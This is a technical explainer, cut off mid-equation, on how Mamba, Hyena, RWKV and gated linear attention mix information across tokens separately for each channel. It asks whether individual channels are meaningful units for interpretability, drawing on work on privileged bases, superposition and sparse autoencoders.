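# Channel-independent sequence mixing in Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, and what model channels mean

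## Channels, sequence mixing and privileged bases

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each one into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer revises these vectors, and the model uses the result to assign a probability to every possible next token. A channel is one position in these vectors, such as the 17th number for every token. Most language models are transformers, which move information between tokens using attention. Mamba, Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention are alternatives that need less computation than attention on long texts. Gated linear attention can forget at several rates at once, but the channels it carries forward within one group still share the same weights over past tokens, as they do in attention. In Mamba, Hyena and the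 original RWKV, the step that moves information between tokens works on one channel at a time, and each channel has its own rate of forgetting or its own filter over past tokens. This raises the question of whether a single channel in such a model is a meaningful unit that a researcher could label, monitor or switch off, or whether it only holds a mixture of things.

### The vector behind each token

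Vectors in current models are long. The models trained in *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) have between 768 and 5,120 channels. Each model has the same number of channels at every depth, because every layer adds its result to one running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes a result, and multiplies that by another matrix before adding it back. The paper describes transformers, but Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream.

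Research communities use different words for coordinates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that has just passed through an elementwise nonlinearity (a function applied to each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero). It calls every other coordinate a "unit" or "dimension". Papers on Mamba and RWKV usually use "channel", whether or not the coordinate has passed through a nonlinearity.

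### Mixing across tokens and mixing across channels

The vectors of a text form a table with one row per token and one column per channel. Sequence mixing combines entries from different rows, while channel mixing combines entries from different columns of the same row. In a transformer, the feedforward block (also called the MLP) does the channel mixing. *BatchParScale* (2026) defines this block as applying the same map to each token's vector, with no exchange between positions.

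Attention does the sequence mixing. For the token at position t it computes

y_t = Σ_{j≤t} α_{t,j} v_j,

where v_j, the value vector, is a linear projection of the vector at position j, and α_{t,j} is a single number that expresses how well token j matches what token t is looking for. That one number multiplies the whole of v_j. If a token receives the weight 0.3, all its value coordinates arrive at three tenths of their strength. A transformer layer runs several such heads side by side, each with its own weights and its own short value vector, often of 64 or 128 coordinates. The weights therefore differ from head to head, but never between the coordinates of one head.

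A channel-independent mixer gives the weight a third index, c, for the channel:

y_{t,c} = Σ_{j≤t} k_{t,j,c} v_{j,c}.

Suppose a sequence has three tokens and two channels, and the first channel keeps a tenth of its memory at each step while the second keeps nine tenths. The first channel then weights the tokens by 0.01, 0.1 and 1, from oldest to newest, and the second weights them by 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first channel's output is close to a copy of the latest token, and the second's is close to a sum over all three. No single attention head could produce both outputs from the same value vectors.

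RWKV builds on the Attention Free Transformer, which learns one scalar for each pair of positions. Peng and colleagues replaced these scalars with a vector w of non-negative numbers, one for each channel. A token n steps back has the positional weight e^(−nw), which decays at a different rate in each channel. Hyena instead gives each channel a long learned filter.

Channels are independent only in the sequence-mixing step, where past values of channel c feed only into the output of channel c. Even there, the mixing weights may depend on all channels. In Mamba, for example, a projection of the whole vector sets how fast each channel's state decays. The matrices before and after this step also mix channels. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) notes that most designs alternate sequence-mixing layers with separate channel-mixing layers, whereas Mamba combines both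 in one layer.

RWKV's names for its two blocks, "time mixing" and "channel mixing", can be misleading. Time mixing is the sequence mixing just described, and it runs separately in each channel. Channel mixing is the feedforward block, which *The Evolution of RWKV* (2024) likens to the feedforward layers of a transformer. But channel mixing also does a little sequence mixing, because its inputs blend the current token's vector with the previous token's, a technique called token shift.

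### A memory that decays

The simplest memory of this kind is a single number h that shrinks by a fixed factor at each token and then takes in the new input:

h_t = a·h_(t−1) + x_t, with a between 0 and 1.

Writing out the earlier steps gives h_t = x_t + a·x_(t−1) + a²·x_(t−2) + …, so an input from n tokens ago survives at the fraction aⁿ. The factor a is the decay. The half-life is the number of tokens after which half of an input remains. Setting aⁿ = 1/2 and solving for n gives

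half-life = ln 2 / (−ln a).

A decay of 0.5 has a half-life of one token, 0.9 about 6.6 tokens, 0.99 about 69 and 0.999 about 693. Small differences near 1 change the half-life a lot, so raw decays are hard to interpret until they are converted into half-lives. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained RWKV on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Gu and Dao (2023) trained their Mamba language models on sequences of 2,048.

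In RWKV as Peng and colleagues first published it, each channel has a constant decay, e^(−w), so its half-life is ln 2 / w. Mamba recomputes the decay at every token, so the fraction of an old input that remains is the product of all the decays since. One token with a decay near zero can erase information that a channel had held for hundreds of tokens. A half-life therefore describes a Mamba channel only for some typical value of its decay.

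### Residual channels, inner channels and state indices

The memory does not sit in the residual stream. Before the scan, the pass along the text that updates the memory, an input projection turns the residual vector into a new vector inside the layer, and the coordinates of that second vector are the inner channels. In a state-space layer such as Mamba's, each inner channel in turn owns several memory cells, and a state index numbers these cells. For a layer with 1,000 residual channels, an inner vector twice as wide (the expansion that Gu and Dao use throughout) and, say, 16 cells for each inner channel, the path looks like this:

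> residual stream (1,000 residual channels) → input projection → inner vector (2,000 inner channels) → scan (16 state indices inside each inner channel, 32,000 memory cells in all) → output projection → residual stream (1,000 residual channels)

Because the input projection is a full matrix, inner channel 7 is a weighted sum of all the residual channels and has no special tie to residual channel 7. Sharing a number doesn't relate inner channels in different layers either. Each inner channel's 16 state cells contribute only to that channel's output, through a weighted sum. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) writes Mamba's state-space equation once and applies it to each channel separately. The cells of one channel can decay at different rates, so a Mamba channel can have as many half-lives as cells.

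Mamba-2 groups inner channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one decay rate. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) represents a head's memory as a table with one row per state index and one column per channel.

### The rotation test

Whether single channels are worth studying depends first on whether the coordinate axes are special. A rotation can test this, because it preserves all lengths and angles but makes each new coordinate a mix of the old ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with the simplest case, a network of two matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we rotate the intermediate vector W₁x by a matrix O and replace W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, the output stays the same. The network's function therefore doesn't determine what any single coordinate of the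 intermediate vector represents.

The trick fails if there is a ReLU between the two matrices. ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. A basis is privileged when the architecture or training singles out its axes, so that rotating the vector would change the computation or its statistics. Unequal decays, one per inner channel, also act along particular axes, but working out how much freedom they leave to change the basis takes some algebra.

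The residual stream passes the test almost perfectly, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices that can absorb the rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works through the compensating changes step by step and shows that the compensated network matches the original to about 14 decimal places, while a rotation without compensation changes the function. The remaining obstacle is normalization, which rescales the vector before each layer and often has a learned gain for every channel. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) removed that obstacle by using a single gain for the whole vector, then applied a random rotation to a trained transformer. Its loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed.

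Their model still had a privileged basis in the statistical sense. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, and their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, should be 3. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in a 200-million-parameter model, and almost exactly 3 after rotating the same activations. They tentatively attributed the effect to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Axes can therefore stand out in the data even where the equations treat all directions alike, so calling a basis privileged is ambiguous without specifying whether this refers to the data or the equations.

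A privileged direction need not be a coordinate axis either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 transformers and found their residual streams organized around the direction the output layer associates with the token the model is about to predict. That direction changes from token to token and is generally spread across many channels.

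### Special axes and meaningful axes

People often confuse the claim that the computation distinguishes the axes with the claim that meaningful features lie along them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is French" or "a quotation is open", that the model represents as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats the first claim as a minimal condition for asking about the second, but not a guarantee of it, because features often fail to line up with a privileged basis. A channel with a half-life of 700 tokens has that half-life whatever it stores, and it could store a blend of the language, the topic and whether a quotation is open.

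Brown and colleagues give evidence on the first claim from a small image classifier. They rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. The axes clearly mattered, because retraining could not undo the damage and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. They also compared networks of another design that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. The individual neurons did not match up, even after the best possible renumbering, so each network depended on its own axes and training did not lead them to a common set. Neither result shows what any individual neuron represented.

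Superposition, in which a vector represents more features than it has coordinates, is one reason features don't always align with axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this with a tiny network that compresses a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs the list through a ReLU. Given five features and two dimensions, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest if all the features are active most of the time. When each feature is rarely active, the network fits more of them into the same plane, some in opposite directions. This causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates its neighbours, and the ReLU filters out the smaller errors. Without the ReLU, superposition never appears in this network. The paper notes that it is unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, but *A Toy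 Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still describes interference between weights as a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on a single example.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such units because there are more features than coordinates, so some features must share one. Features that are misaligned with the coordinates also produce them, even without superposition. For example, two features along the diagonals of a plane are orthogonal, but both coordinates respond to both features. A polysemantic channel is therefore weak evidence for superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats polysemantic neurons as common and sees little reason to expect features of the residual stream to align with its coordinates.

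A sparse autoencoder can find feature directions whether or not they line up with the coordinate axes. It is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation vector has coordinates, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the number or total strength of the directions used. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The same method can test whether individual inner channels are meaningful units. A learned direction with nearly all its weight on one inner channel would be evidence that the channel is such a unit, while a direction spread over hundreds would be evidence against it.

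Dictionaries do not transfer between separately trained models without adjustment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small transformer, each trained from a different random start. A dictionary from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess would. After a single rotation fitted to the pair, it captured 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The paper concludes that the residual bases of separately trained models are random rotations of one another, and supports this with the distance of the fitted rotations from the identity matrix. That distance is weak evidence, because it would be almost as large if the models' channels matched one for one but were in a random order.

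## How Mamba scans each channel separately

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) lists the original Mamba layer, now often called Mamba-1, line by line before introducing Mamba-2. The listing makes it fairly easy to see which steps mix channels and which process each channel separately.

### The path through a Mamba-1 block

Call the number of residual channels d and the number of inner channels D = 2d.

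1. The input projection multiplies the residual vector by two separate matrices. One product, x, goes on to the scan. The other, z, bypasses the scan and later serves as a gate.
2. A short depthwise convolution replaces each value of x with a weighted sum of the same channel's values at the last few tokens. "Depthwise" means that each channel has its own small filter and takes no input from the others.
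3. SiLU, an elementwise nonlinearity, turns each value v into v/(1 + e^(−v)). Large positive values pass almost unchanged, and large negative values end up close to zero.
4. The selective scan runs along the text and produces one output y for each inner channel at each token.
5. The gate multiplies y, channel by channel, by SiLU(z).
6. The output projection turns the D gated values back into d values, and the layer adds these to the residual stream.

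The projections in steps 1 and 6 mix all channels and hold most of the block's parameters. With 1,000 residual channels and 2,000 inner channels, their three matrices contain six million weights. The convolution, the SiLU and the gate each act within a channel, but the scan is harder to classify.

### The equations of the scan

The scan comes from the state-space models of control theory, in which a hidden state h follows an input signal x in continuous time:

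h′(τ) = A h(τ) + B x(τ), y(τ) = C h(τ).

A sets how the state fades, B how the input enters it, and C how the output depends on it. Because text arrives token by token, the model must also set a step size Δ, the amount of time that passes between one token and the next. In S4, the earlier state-space model that Mamba builds on, every channel has its own Δ, A, B and C, and all four stay the same throughout the text. Mamba instead computes Δ, B and C from scratch at each token, which Gu and Dao call selection.

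Let x_t be the vector of all D inner channels at token t, after the convolution and the SiLU. The layer first computes

Δ_t = softplus(W₂W₁x_t + b), B_t = W_B x_t, C_t = W_C x_t,

where the W's are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and softplus(v) = ln(1 + e^v) keeps every step size positive. Then, for inner channel c and state index m, which runs from 1 to N (often 16), it updates

h_{t,c,m} = exp(Δ_{t,c} A_{c,m}) · h_{t−1,c,m} + Δ_{t,c} B_{t,m} x_{t,c}

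y_{t,c} = Σ_m C_{t,m} h_{t,c,m}.

The entries of A are negative, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1 and is the decay factor for one memory cell at one token. The old state, the new input and the output all have the same index c, so neither line involves a second channel. Some versions of the layer also add x_{t,c}, multiplied by a learned weight, to the output of channel c.

| Quantity | Size | Belongs to | Changes with each token? |
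|---|---|---|---|
| Step size Δ_t | D | one value per inner channel | yes |
| State matrix A | D × N | one row per inner channel | no |
| State h_t | D × N | one row per inner channel | yes |
| Input vector B_t | N | all inner channels together | yes |
| Output vector C_t | N | all inner channels together | yes |

In Gu and Dao's algorithm, A has D rows, one per channel, and Dao and Gu later described Mamba-1 as a layer in which every channel has its own dynamics A. *MambaSL* (Jung and Kim, 2026), a study of Mamba for classifying time series, instead writes a single A for all channels. This is accurate at the start of training, because Gu and Dao's default gives every row the same values, −1, −2 and so on down to −N. Training can then make the rows differ. How long a channel's memory lasts therefore depends on both its Δ and its row of A.

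The input term also has two versions. Gu and Dao's paper uses the zero-order hold, a textbook rule that treats the input as constant between tokens. It puts (exp(ΔA) − 1)/A where the update above has Δ. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code uses plain Δ, and they derive this as an approximation in its own right. The choice hardly matters for small step sizes, but it can matter for large ones. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.01, the zero-order hold gives 0.00995 and the code gives 0.01. With Δ = 5, the zero-order hold gives 0.993 and the code gives 5.

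### Δ as a gate

Gu and Dao explain Δ by comparing it with the gates of older recurrent networks. Take a channel with a single memory cell, set A = −1 and B = 1, and use the zero-order hold. If v is the number that goes into the softplus, then Δ = ln(1 + e^v), and so e^(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^v). Write g = 1 − e^(−Δ), which equals 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and lies between 0 and 1. The update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t.

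The gate g_t is the share of the memory that the new token replaces. A large Δ makes g_t close to 1, so the channel replaces its history with the current input, while a small Δ makes g_t close to 0, so the channel keeps its history and almost ignores the token.

If Δ stays constant, a cell's half-life is ln 2 / (Δ|A|) tokens. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.01, which is within the range Gu and Dao use to initialise Δ, the decay is 0.990 and the half-life is 69 tokens. Raising Δ to 0.5 lowers the decay to 0.607 and the half-life to 1.4 tokens. Another cell in the same channel, with A = −16, has a decay of 0.852 and a half-life of about 4 tokens at Δ = 0.01.

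Gu and Dao suggest two uses for such a gate: skipping filler words such as "um", and clearing the memory where one document ends and another begins. They tested selection on Selective Copying, an artificial task in which the tokens to memorize sit at random positions among irrelevant ones. A Mamba block reached 99.8 percent accuracy with the selective scan and 56.4 percent with S4's fixed parameters instead. Both versions had the elementwise gate of step 5, which only rescales the current token's output and so cannot change the memory. The selective scan makes Δ, B and C all depend on the input, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of Δ, which Gu and Dao regard as the main source of the improvement.

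The gate picture is exact only for the Mamba paper's version of the update, which uses the zero-order hold. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) extends the picture to cells with any A and B_t. Under the zero-order hold, each step moves the cell to a weighted average of its old value and a target, B_t x_t/|A|, so a cell that starts empty can never exceed the largest target so far. In the released code, the two weights need not add up to 1. At Δ = 0.5 and A = −1, the old memory gets 0.607 and the new input gets 0.5. A very large Δ therefore erases the channel and also writes the new input at a strength that keeps growing with Δ. Humphries and Midgley had to assume an upper limit on Δ to extend their main theorem to the released update.

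### The weight of one token on another

The update describes one step at a time, but it also determines how much an early token contributes to a later output. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, worked this out by substituting the update into itself until only inputs remain. For channel c, starting from an empty memory,

y_{t,c} = Σ_{j≤t} k_{t,j,c} x_{j,c}, with

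k_{t,j,c} = Σ_m C_{t,m} · exp(A_{c,m}(Δ_{j+1,c} + … + Δ_{t,c})) · Δ_{j,c} B_{j,m}.

This is the general formula for a channel-independent mixer with Mamba's weights filled in. The last factor is how strongly token j writes to memory cell m, the exponential is the fraction that survives until token t, and C_{t,m} is the weight with which token t reads the cell. Ali and colleagues compare B_j, scaled by Δ, to the key of an attention layer and C_t to the query, the two vectors whose match sets an attention weight. Ordinary attention has no counterpart to the exponential. Mamba also lacks attention's softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so a token's weight in Mamba can be negative.

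Inside the exponential, the step sizes since token j add up to an elapsed time. A hundred tokens at Δ = 0.01 add up to one unit of time, after which a cell with A = −1 retains 37 percent of its content. A single token at Δ = 5 adds five units and leaves less than 1 percent. Each channel has its own step sizes, so much more time can elapse in one channel than in another over the same passage.

Ali and colleagues count a separate matrix of token-to-token weights for each channel and state index. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels where a comparable transformer has three attention heads, so it produces more than a hundred times as many matrices for every state index. Their analysis also shows that these matrices are less varied than their number suggests. Only A and Δ differ between channels, while all channels use the same B_j to write to the state and the same C_t to read from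 it. The matrices are therefore variations on a common pattern, stretched or compressed in time.

The simpler of the paper's two methods for making heat maps of the image regions behind a classification averages the matrices over all channels in a layer. Maps from both methods did about as well as equivalent maps from transformers on standard explainability measures. This supports hidden attention as a description of whole layers, but averaging discards the differences between channels that would make a single one interesting.

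### Where the channels influence one another

The formula for k_{t,j,c} contains channel c's step sizes and no other channel's, but the layer computes those step sizes from every channel. For a token k between tokens j and t, the value of inner channel 8 enters the projection that gives Δ_{k,7}, so it affects how much of channel 7's memory survives that token. If a researcher sets channel 8 to zero before the scan in a Mamba-1 layer, the step sizes of the other 1,999 channels can shift, and so can B_t and C_t. The model's output can then change because of these shifts as well as the loss of what channel 8 had stored.

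The step sizes also cannot vary independently across channels. The matrix W₁ compresses all D channels into R numbers, where R is a small fraction of D, and W₂ expands these into D values. Before the softplus, the thousands of step sizes at a token are therefore fixed offsets plus a combination of only R patterns. Gu and Dao started with R = 1, reasoning that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it, and then generalized to larger R. Because the step sizes all depend on the same few numbers, a group of channels may lengthen or shorten its memory together.

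B_t and C_t link the channels more subtly. Suppose channel 7 has the value 1 at every token. The amount it writes to memory cell m is then Δ_{t,7} B_{t,m}, where B_{t,m} is a weighted sum of all the inner channels. Channel 7's memory would therefore record the other channels, even though its own input carried no information. Real channels are unlikely to be so extreme, but the equations guarantee only that a channel writes nothing when its input is zero. When its input is nonzero, it may store information about any of the other channels through the factors that multiply its input.

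Jung and Kim similarly describe Δ as setting the pace of each channel, and B and C as mixing channels once they depend on the input. S4 has no such mixing inside its scan, because each channel has its own fixed B and C. Jung and Kim built a one-layer model in which Δ, B and C could each be switched between a fixed value for each channel and one computed from the input. Across 30 time-series datasets, the simpler settings often did better, contrary to what Gu and Dao found when they tested the same components. This is at most a hint that the links between channels are sometimes unnecessary, because a one-layer model that classifies sensor readings is very different from a language model.

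### Mamba-2 gives each head a single clock

In Mamba-2 the decay that a head's channels share also covers all their memory cells. A head has P channels, usually 64 or 128, and Dao and Gu's update for it is

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + B_t x_tᵀ, y_t = H_tᵀ C_t,

where x_t now holds the P channels of the head, H_t is a table with N rows and P columns, and a_t is a single number between 0 and 1. (B_t here already includes the factor Δ.) In a layer with 2,048 inner channels and heads of 64, the scan uses 32 different decays at each token. A Mamba-1 layer of the same width with 16 cells per channel uses 32,768. Dao and Gu accepted this loss of flexibility because the simpler update lets graphics processors use fast matrix multiplication. Their scan ran two to eight times faster than Mamba-1's and allowed much larger memories.

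Channels in Mamba-2 are still independent in the strict sense that column p of the table receives input only from channel p, and no column feeds into another. But the weight of token j on token t is now a_{j+1}···a_t · C_tᵀB_j, which is the same for every channel in a head, as in an attention head. Only steps outside the scan, such as the elementwise gate, treat a head's channels differently. In the standard design the heads also share B_t and C_t, so only the decay differs between heads.

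Mamba-2 makes two other changes that affect how channels interact. First, it computes Δ, B and C directly from the residual vector, whereas Mamba-1 computes them from the inner channels after the convolution. Editing one inner channel of Mamba-2 after the input projection therefore doesn't change that layer's Δ, B or C, which makes the experiment cleaner than the same edit in Mamba-1. Second, Mamba-2 adds a normalization step before the output projection that rescales the channels in groups, so one very large channel can shrink the others in its group at the same token. Dao and Gu tested both changes in a model of about 130 million parameters. Computing Δ, B and C from the residual vector lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.76 to 11.66, and adding the normalization lowered it to 11.49.

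The published comparisons don't show clearly how much a separate step size for each channel helps. Dao and Gu's 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 averaged 60.2 percent on a set of standard tests and the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 averaged 59.9 percent, but Mamba-2 also had a larger memory. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Dao and Gu, later wrote that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power and performs worse than Mamba-1 when both need the same amount of computation to run. However, Mamba-2 was better at recalling stored pairs even when the two models had memories of equal size, and Dao and Gu were not sure which part of its design caused the improvement.

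### What Mamba-3 does to the separation

Mamba-3 keeps the heads and their shared decay, and replaces the update itself. For one channel, with h_t and B_t as vectors over its N memory cells, Lahoti and colleagues write

h_t = α_t R_t h_{t−1} + β_t R_t B_{t−1} x_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t,

with α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t), β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. The number λ_t, between 0 and 1, comes from the current token and divides the new input between this token and the previous one. Setting λ_t = 1 and removing the rotation R_t recovers Mamba-2's update. A_t, which Mamba-2 keeps fixed for each head, now also comes from the token, though the authors found that this made little difference to performance.

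The extra term uses the same channel's previous input, so it doesn't mix channels. It also partly replaces the short convolution, which Mamba-3 drops. In a 440-million-parameter model, putting the convolution back raised perplexity slightly, from 15.72 to 15.85.

The rotation mixes memory cells only within a channel. R_t turns the cells two at a time, each pair by an angle computed from the token. This lets the memory track states that a purely fading memory cannot. To track whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even, for example, a pair can make a half turn at every 1 and stay still at every 0. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100 percent on this task and Mamba-2 scored 0.9 percent. The rotation also makes memory lengths harder to read off. The decay still sets the size of a pair, but either cell in it can change sign or pass through zero without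 the channel having forgotten anything.

The third change, a multi-input, multi-output version, is the one most likely to raise doubts about independence. In some earlier models with this name, such as S5, the whole input vector feeds one joint state, and no channel has a memory of its own. Mamba-3's version works differently. B_t becomes a table of R columns, four in the experiments, and each channel supplies R inputs. But those R inputs are copies of the channel's single value, each multiplied by its own learned constant. Channel p of a head therefore writes

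x_{t,p} · (w_{p,1} B_t^(1) + … + w_{p,R} B_t^(R))

to its own column of memory, and no other column receives any of it. The output side likewise combines each channel's R outputs without crossing into another channel.

The channels therefore stay separate, and they can differ from one another more than in Mamba-2. All the channels of a head still fade at the same rate. But the constants w_{p,r} differ from channel to channel, so each channel writes with its own blend of the four B vectors, and it has its own constants for combining what it reads out. Two channels in one head can therefore give the same past token different weights, which is impossible in Mamba-2. Lahoti and colleagues had a different aim, which was to use processor capacity that sits idle when the model generates text. At 1.5 billion parameters, the four-input version averaged 57.6 percent on standard tests, against 56.4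 percent for the single-input version. The researchers did not test whether the gain comes from channels that differ more or from the extra computation.

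## Separate filters and decays in Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention

Mamba's equations give each inner channel a memory that fades at a rate the layer recomputes at every token. Hyena gives each inner channel a list of weights, one for every distance into the past, instead of a fading memory. RWKV-4, the first official release of RWKV, gives each channel a single fixed decay. Gated linear attention and the later RWKV versions also have many decays, but these don't belong to the channels that carry content forward. In the newest designs, one memory cell can pass its content to another.

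### Hyena's convolutions and products

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) introduced the Hyena layer, which alternates causal convolutions with elementwise products. The convolution replaces a channel's value at each token with a weighted sum of that channel's present and past values, where each weight depends only on how far back the value lies. The elementwise product multiplies two vectors channel by channel.

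The layer starts by projecting the residual vector into N + 1 inner vectors, v and x^(1) to x^(N), each as wide as the residual stream. A short depthwise convolution follows, as in Mamba. The layer then sets z^(1) = v and, for n from 1 to N, computes

z^(n+1)_{t,c} = x^(n)_{t,c} · Σ_{j≤t} h^(n)_{t−j,c} z^(n)_{j,c}.

The last z is the output, h^(n) is the n-th long filter, which can be as long as the text, and N is the order of the layer. Poli and colleagues used orders 2 and 3 for language. They compute the convolutions with the fast Fourier transform, so the number of operations grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, whereas in attention it grows with the square of the length.

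Substituting one step into the next shows how much token i contributes to token t. For order 2, the weight in channel c is

k_{t,i,c} = x^(2)_{t,c} · Σ_{j=i..t} h^(2)_{t−j,c} x^(1)_{j,c} h^(1)_{j−i,c}.

Each term of the sum is a route from i to t through some token j. The first filter carries the value from i to j, the layer multiplies it by x^(1) at j, and the second filter carries it on to t. The filters are the same for every text, but the x values are computed from the text, so the weights change with the text.

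Every factor in this formula has the index c, so the channels are more strictly separated than in Mamba-1, where each channel's step size depends on all the inner channels. Setting inner channel 8 to zero in all of a Hyena layer's inner vectors leaves inner channel 7 unchanged until the layer's output reaches a matrix that mixes the channels.

### How one network produces every filter

Storing the filters directly would be expensive. An order-2 layer with 1,000 channels and texts of 2,048 tokens would need about four million numbers, and doubling the length would double the count. Poli and colleagues instead train a small feedforward network that takes a distance as input and returns the value of every filter at that distance, N numbers for each channel. For channel c and distance t,

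h_{t,c} = Window_c(t) · FFN_c(PositionalEncoding(t)).

The positional encoding turns the distance into a short vector. The network uses sine as its nonlinearity because ordinary networks tend to miss rapid variation. The number of parameters does not depend on the length of the text.

The filters of a layer are less separate than the formula for a single channel suggests, because the network computes them all with the same hidden layers. If the network's last layer is linear, as is usual, each channel takes its own weighted sum of the same set of curves and multiplies it by its window to get its filter.

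The window is an exponential, e^(−αt), plus a constant so that distant weights don't have to vanish. Poli and colleagues vary α from channel to channel, which pushes the filters towards different lengths. Without the constant, the window would halve every ln 2 / α tokens, like a fixed decay. Inside the window, a filter can take almost any shape. For example, it could put most of its weight on the token exactly 12 steps back, which a single decay cannot do because it always gives more weight to more recent tokens.

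Hyena, which mixes each channel separately, nearly matched a transformer on ordinary text. After 15 billion tokens of training, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer of the same size, and its training took about 18 percent less computation. Poli and colleagues also tested associative recall, in which the model sees pairs of symbols and must return the partner of a given symbol. With 30 symbols and sequences of about 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena scored 97.2 percent, while RWKV scored 2.3 percent. Later tests on harder versions of this task found a weakness in Hyena as well.

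### Tying filters into heads

Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, asked whether each channel needs its own filter. They had noticed that filters become simpler during training. To measure this, they approximated each trained filter by a sum of d terms,

h_t ≈ Σ_{n=1..d} R_n λ_n^(t−1),

where R_n and λ_n are complex numbers, so each term can oscillate as it decays. This is the form of a state-space channel with d memory cells. With 16 terms per filter, a model of 154 million parameters scored 43.1 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 43.2 percent before the replacement. With eight terms it scored zero. The model in this experiment had already tied its filters into heads, but the result suggests that a freely shaped filter ends up doing roughly what 16 cells of a Mamba-like memory could do.

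In MultiHyena, the multi-head version of Hyena, the channels of a head share one long filter. The head takes the outer product of k and v at each token, convolves these products with the shared filter, and multiplies the result by the query vector q. The output at token t is therefore a weighted sum of one of the two vectors over past tokens, where the weight of token j is h_{t−j} times the dot product of the query at t with the other vector at j. This weight doesn't depend on the channel, so all the output channels in a head weight the past identically, as in an attention head.

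A small MultiHyena model trained on 300 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 8.7, lower than the 9.3 reached by both Hyena and a GPT-style transformer. This result doesn't show that separate filters are useless, because MultiHyena also gained the ability to match queries against past tokens and has a larger memory. Either change could account for the improvement.

StripedHyena, a later hybrid model, uses gated long convolutions in some layers and ordinary attention in the others. The attention layers have no separate filter or decay for each channel.

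### RWKV-4: one fixed decay for each channel

An RWKV-4 layer computes three inner vectors at each token, a key k, a value v and a receptance r, and applies a fixed decay rate w_c to inner channel c. Peng and colleagues combine these into

wkv_{t,c} = [ Σ_{i<t} e^(−(t−1−i)w_c + k_{i,c}) v_{i,c} + e^(u_c + k_{t,c}) v_{t,c} ] / [ Σ_{i<t} e^(−(t−1−i)w_c + k_{i,c}) + e^(u_c + k_{t,c}) ].

The denominator adds up the weights in the numerator, so wkv is a weighted average of the channel's past and present values and always lies within their range. The layer then multiplies wkv by a number between 0 and 1 computed from r_{t,c}, and an output projection mixes the channels. The learned constant u_c sets the weight of the current token separately. *A Survey of RWKV* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) lists two differences between RWKV and the Attention Free Transformer, which are this constant and a decay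 that depends on relative position.

The layer only has to store two running numbers per channel, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, rather than the whole past. At every token, it multiplies each number by e^(−w_c) and then adds the new token's contribution.

Although the decay is fixed, a channel can still overwrite its memory, because a token's key sets its initial weight in the average. Suppose a channel has w = 0.1, which gives a half-life of about seven tokens, and most tokens have a key of 0 but one has a key of 5. That token enters the average with a weight of e^5, or about 148, and nearly erases what came before it. Ignoring the current token's separate weight, it takes about 27 further tokens until the newer tokens together weigh as much. The half-life computed from w therefore describes how fast a weight shrinks, but how long a particular value dominates the output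 also depends on the keys.

As in Hyena, the formula for channel c uses no other inner channel. The channel's keys, values and receptances are weighted sums of the residual stream, but the layer doesn't combine them with those of other inner channels until the output projection.

RWKV-4 also has separate constants for each residual channel. Before it computes the key, the layer blends each residual channel's present value with its value at the previous token:

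k_t = W_k (μ_k ⊙ x_t + (1 − μ_k) ⊙ x_{t−1}),

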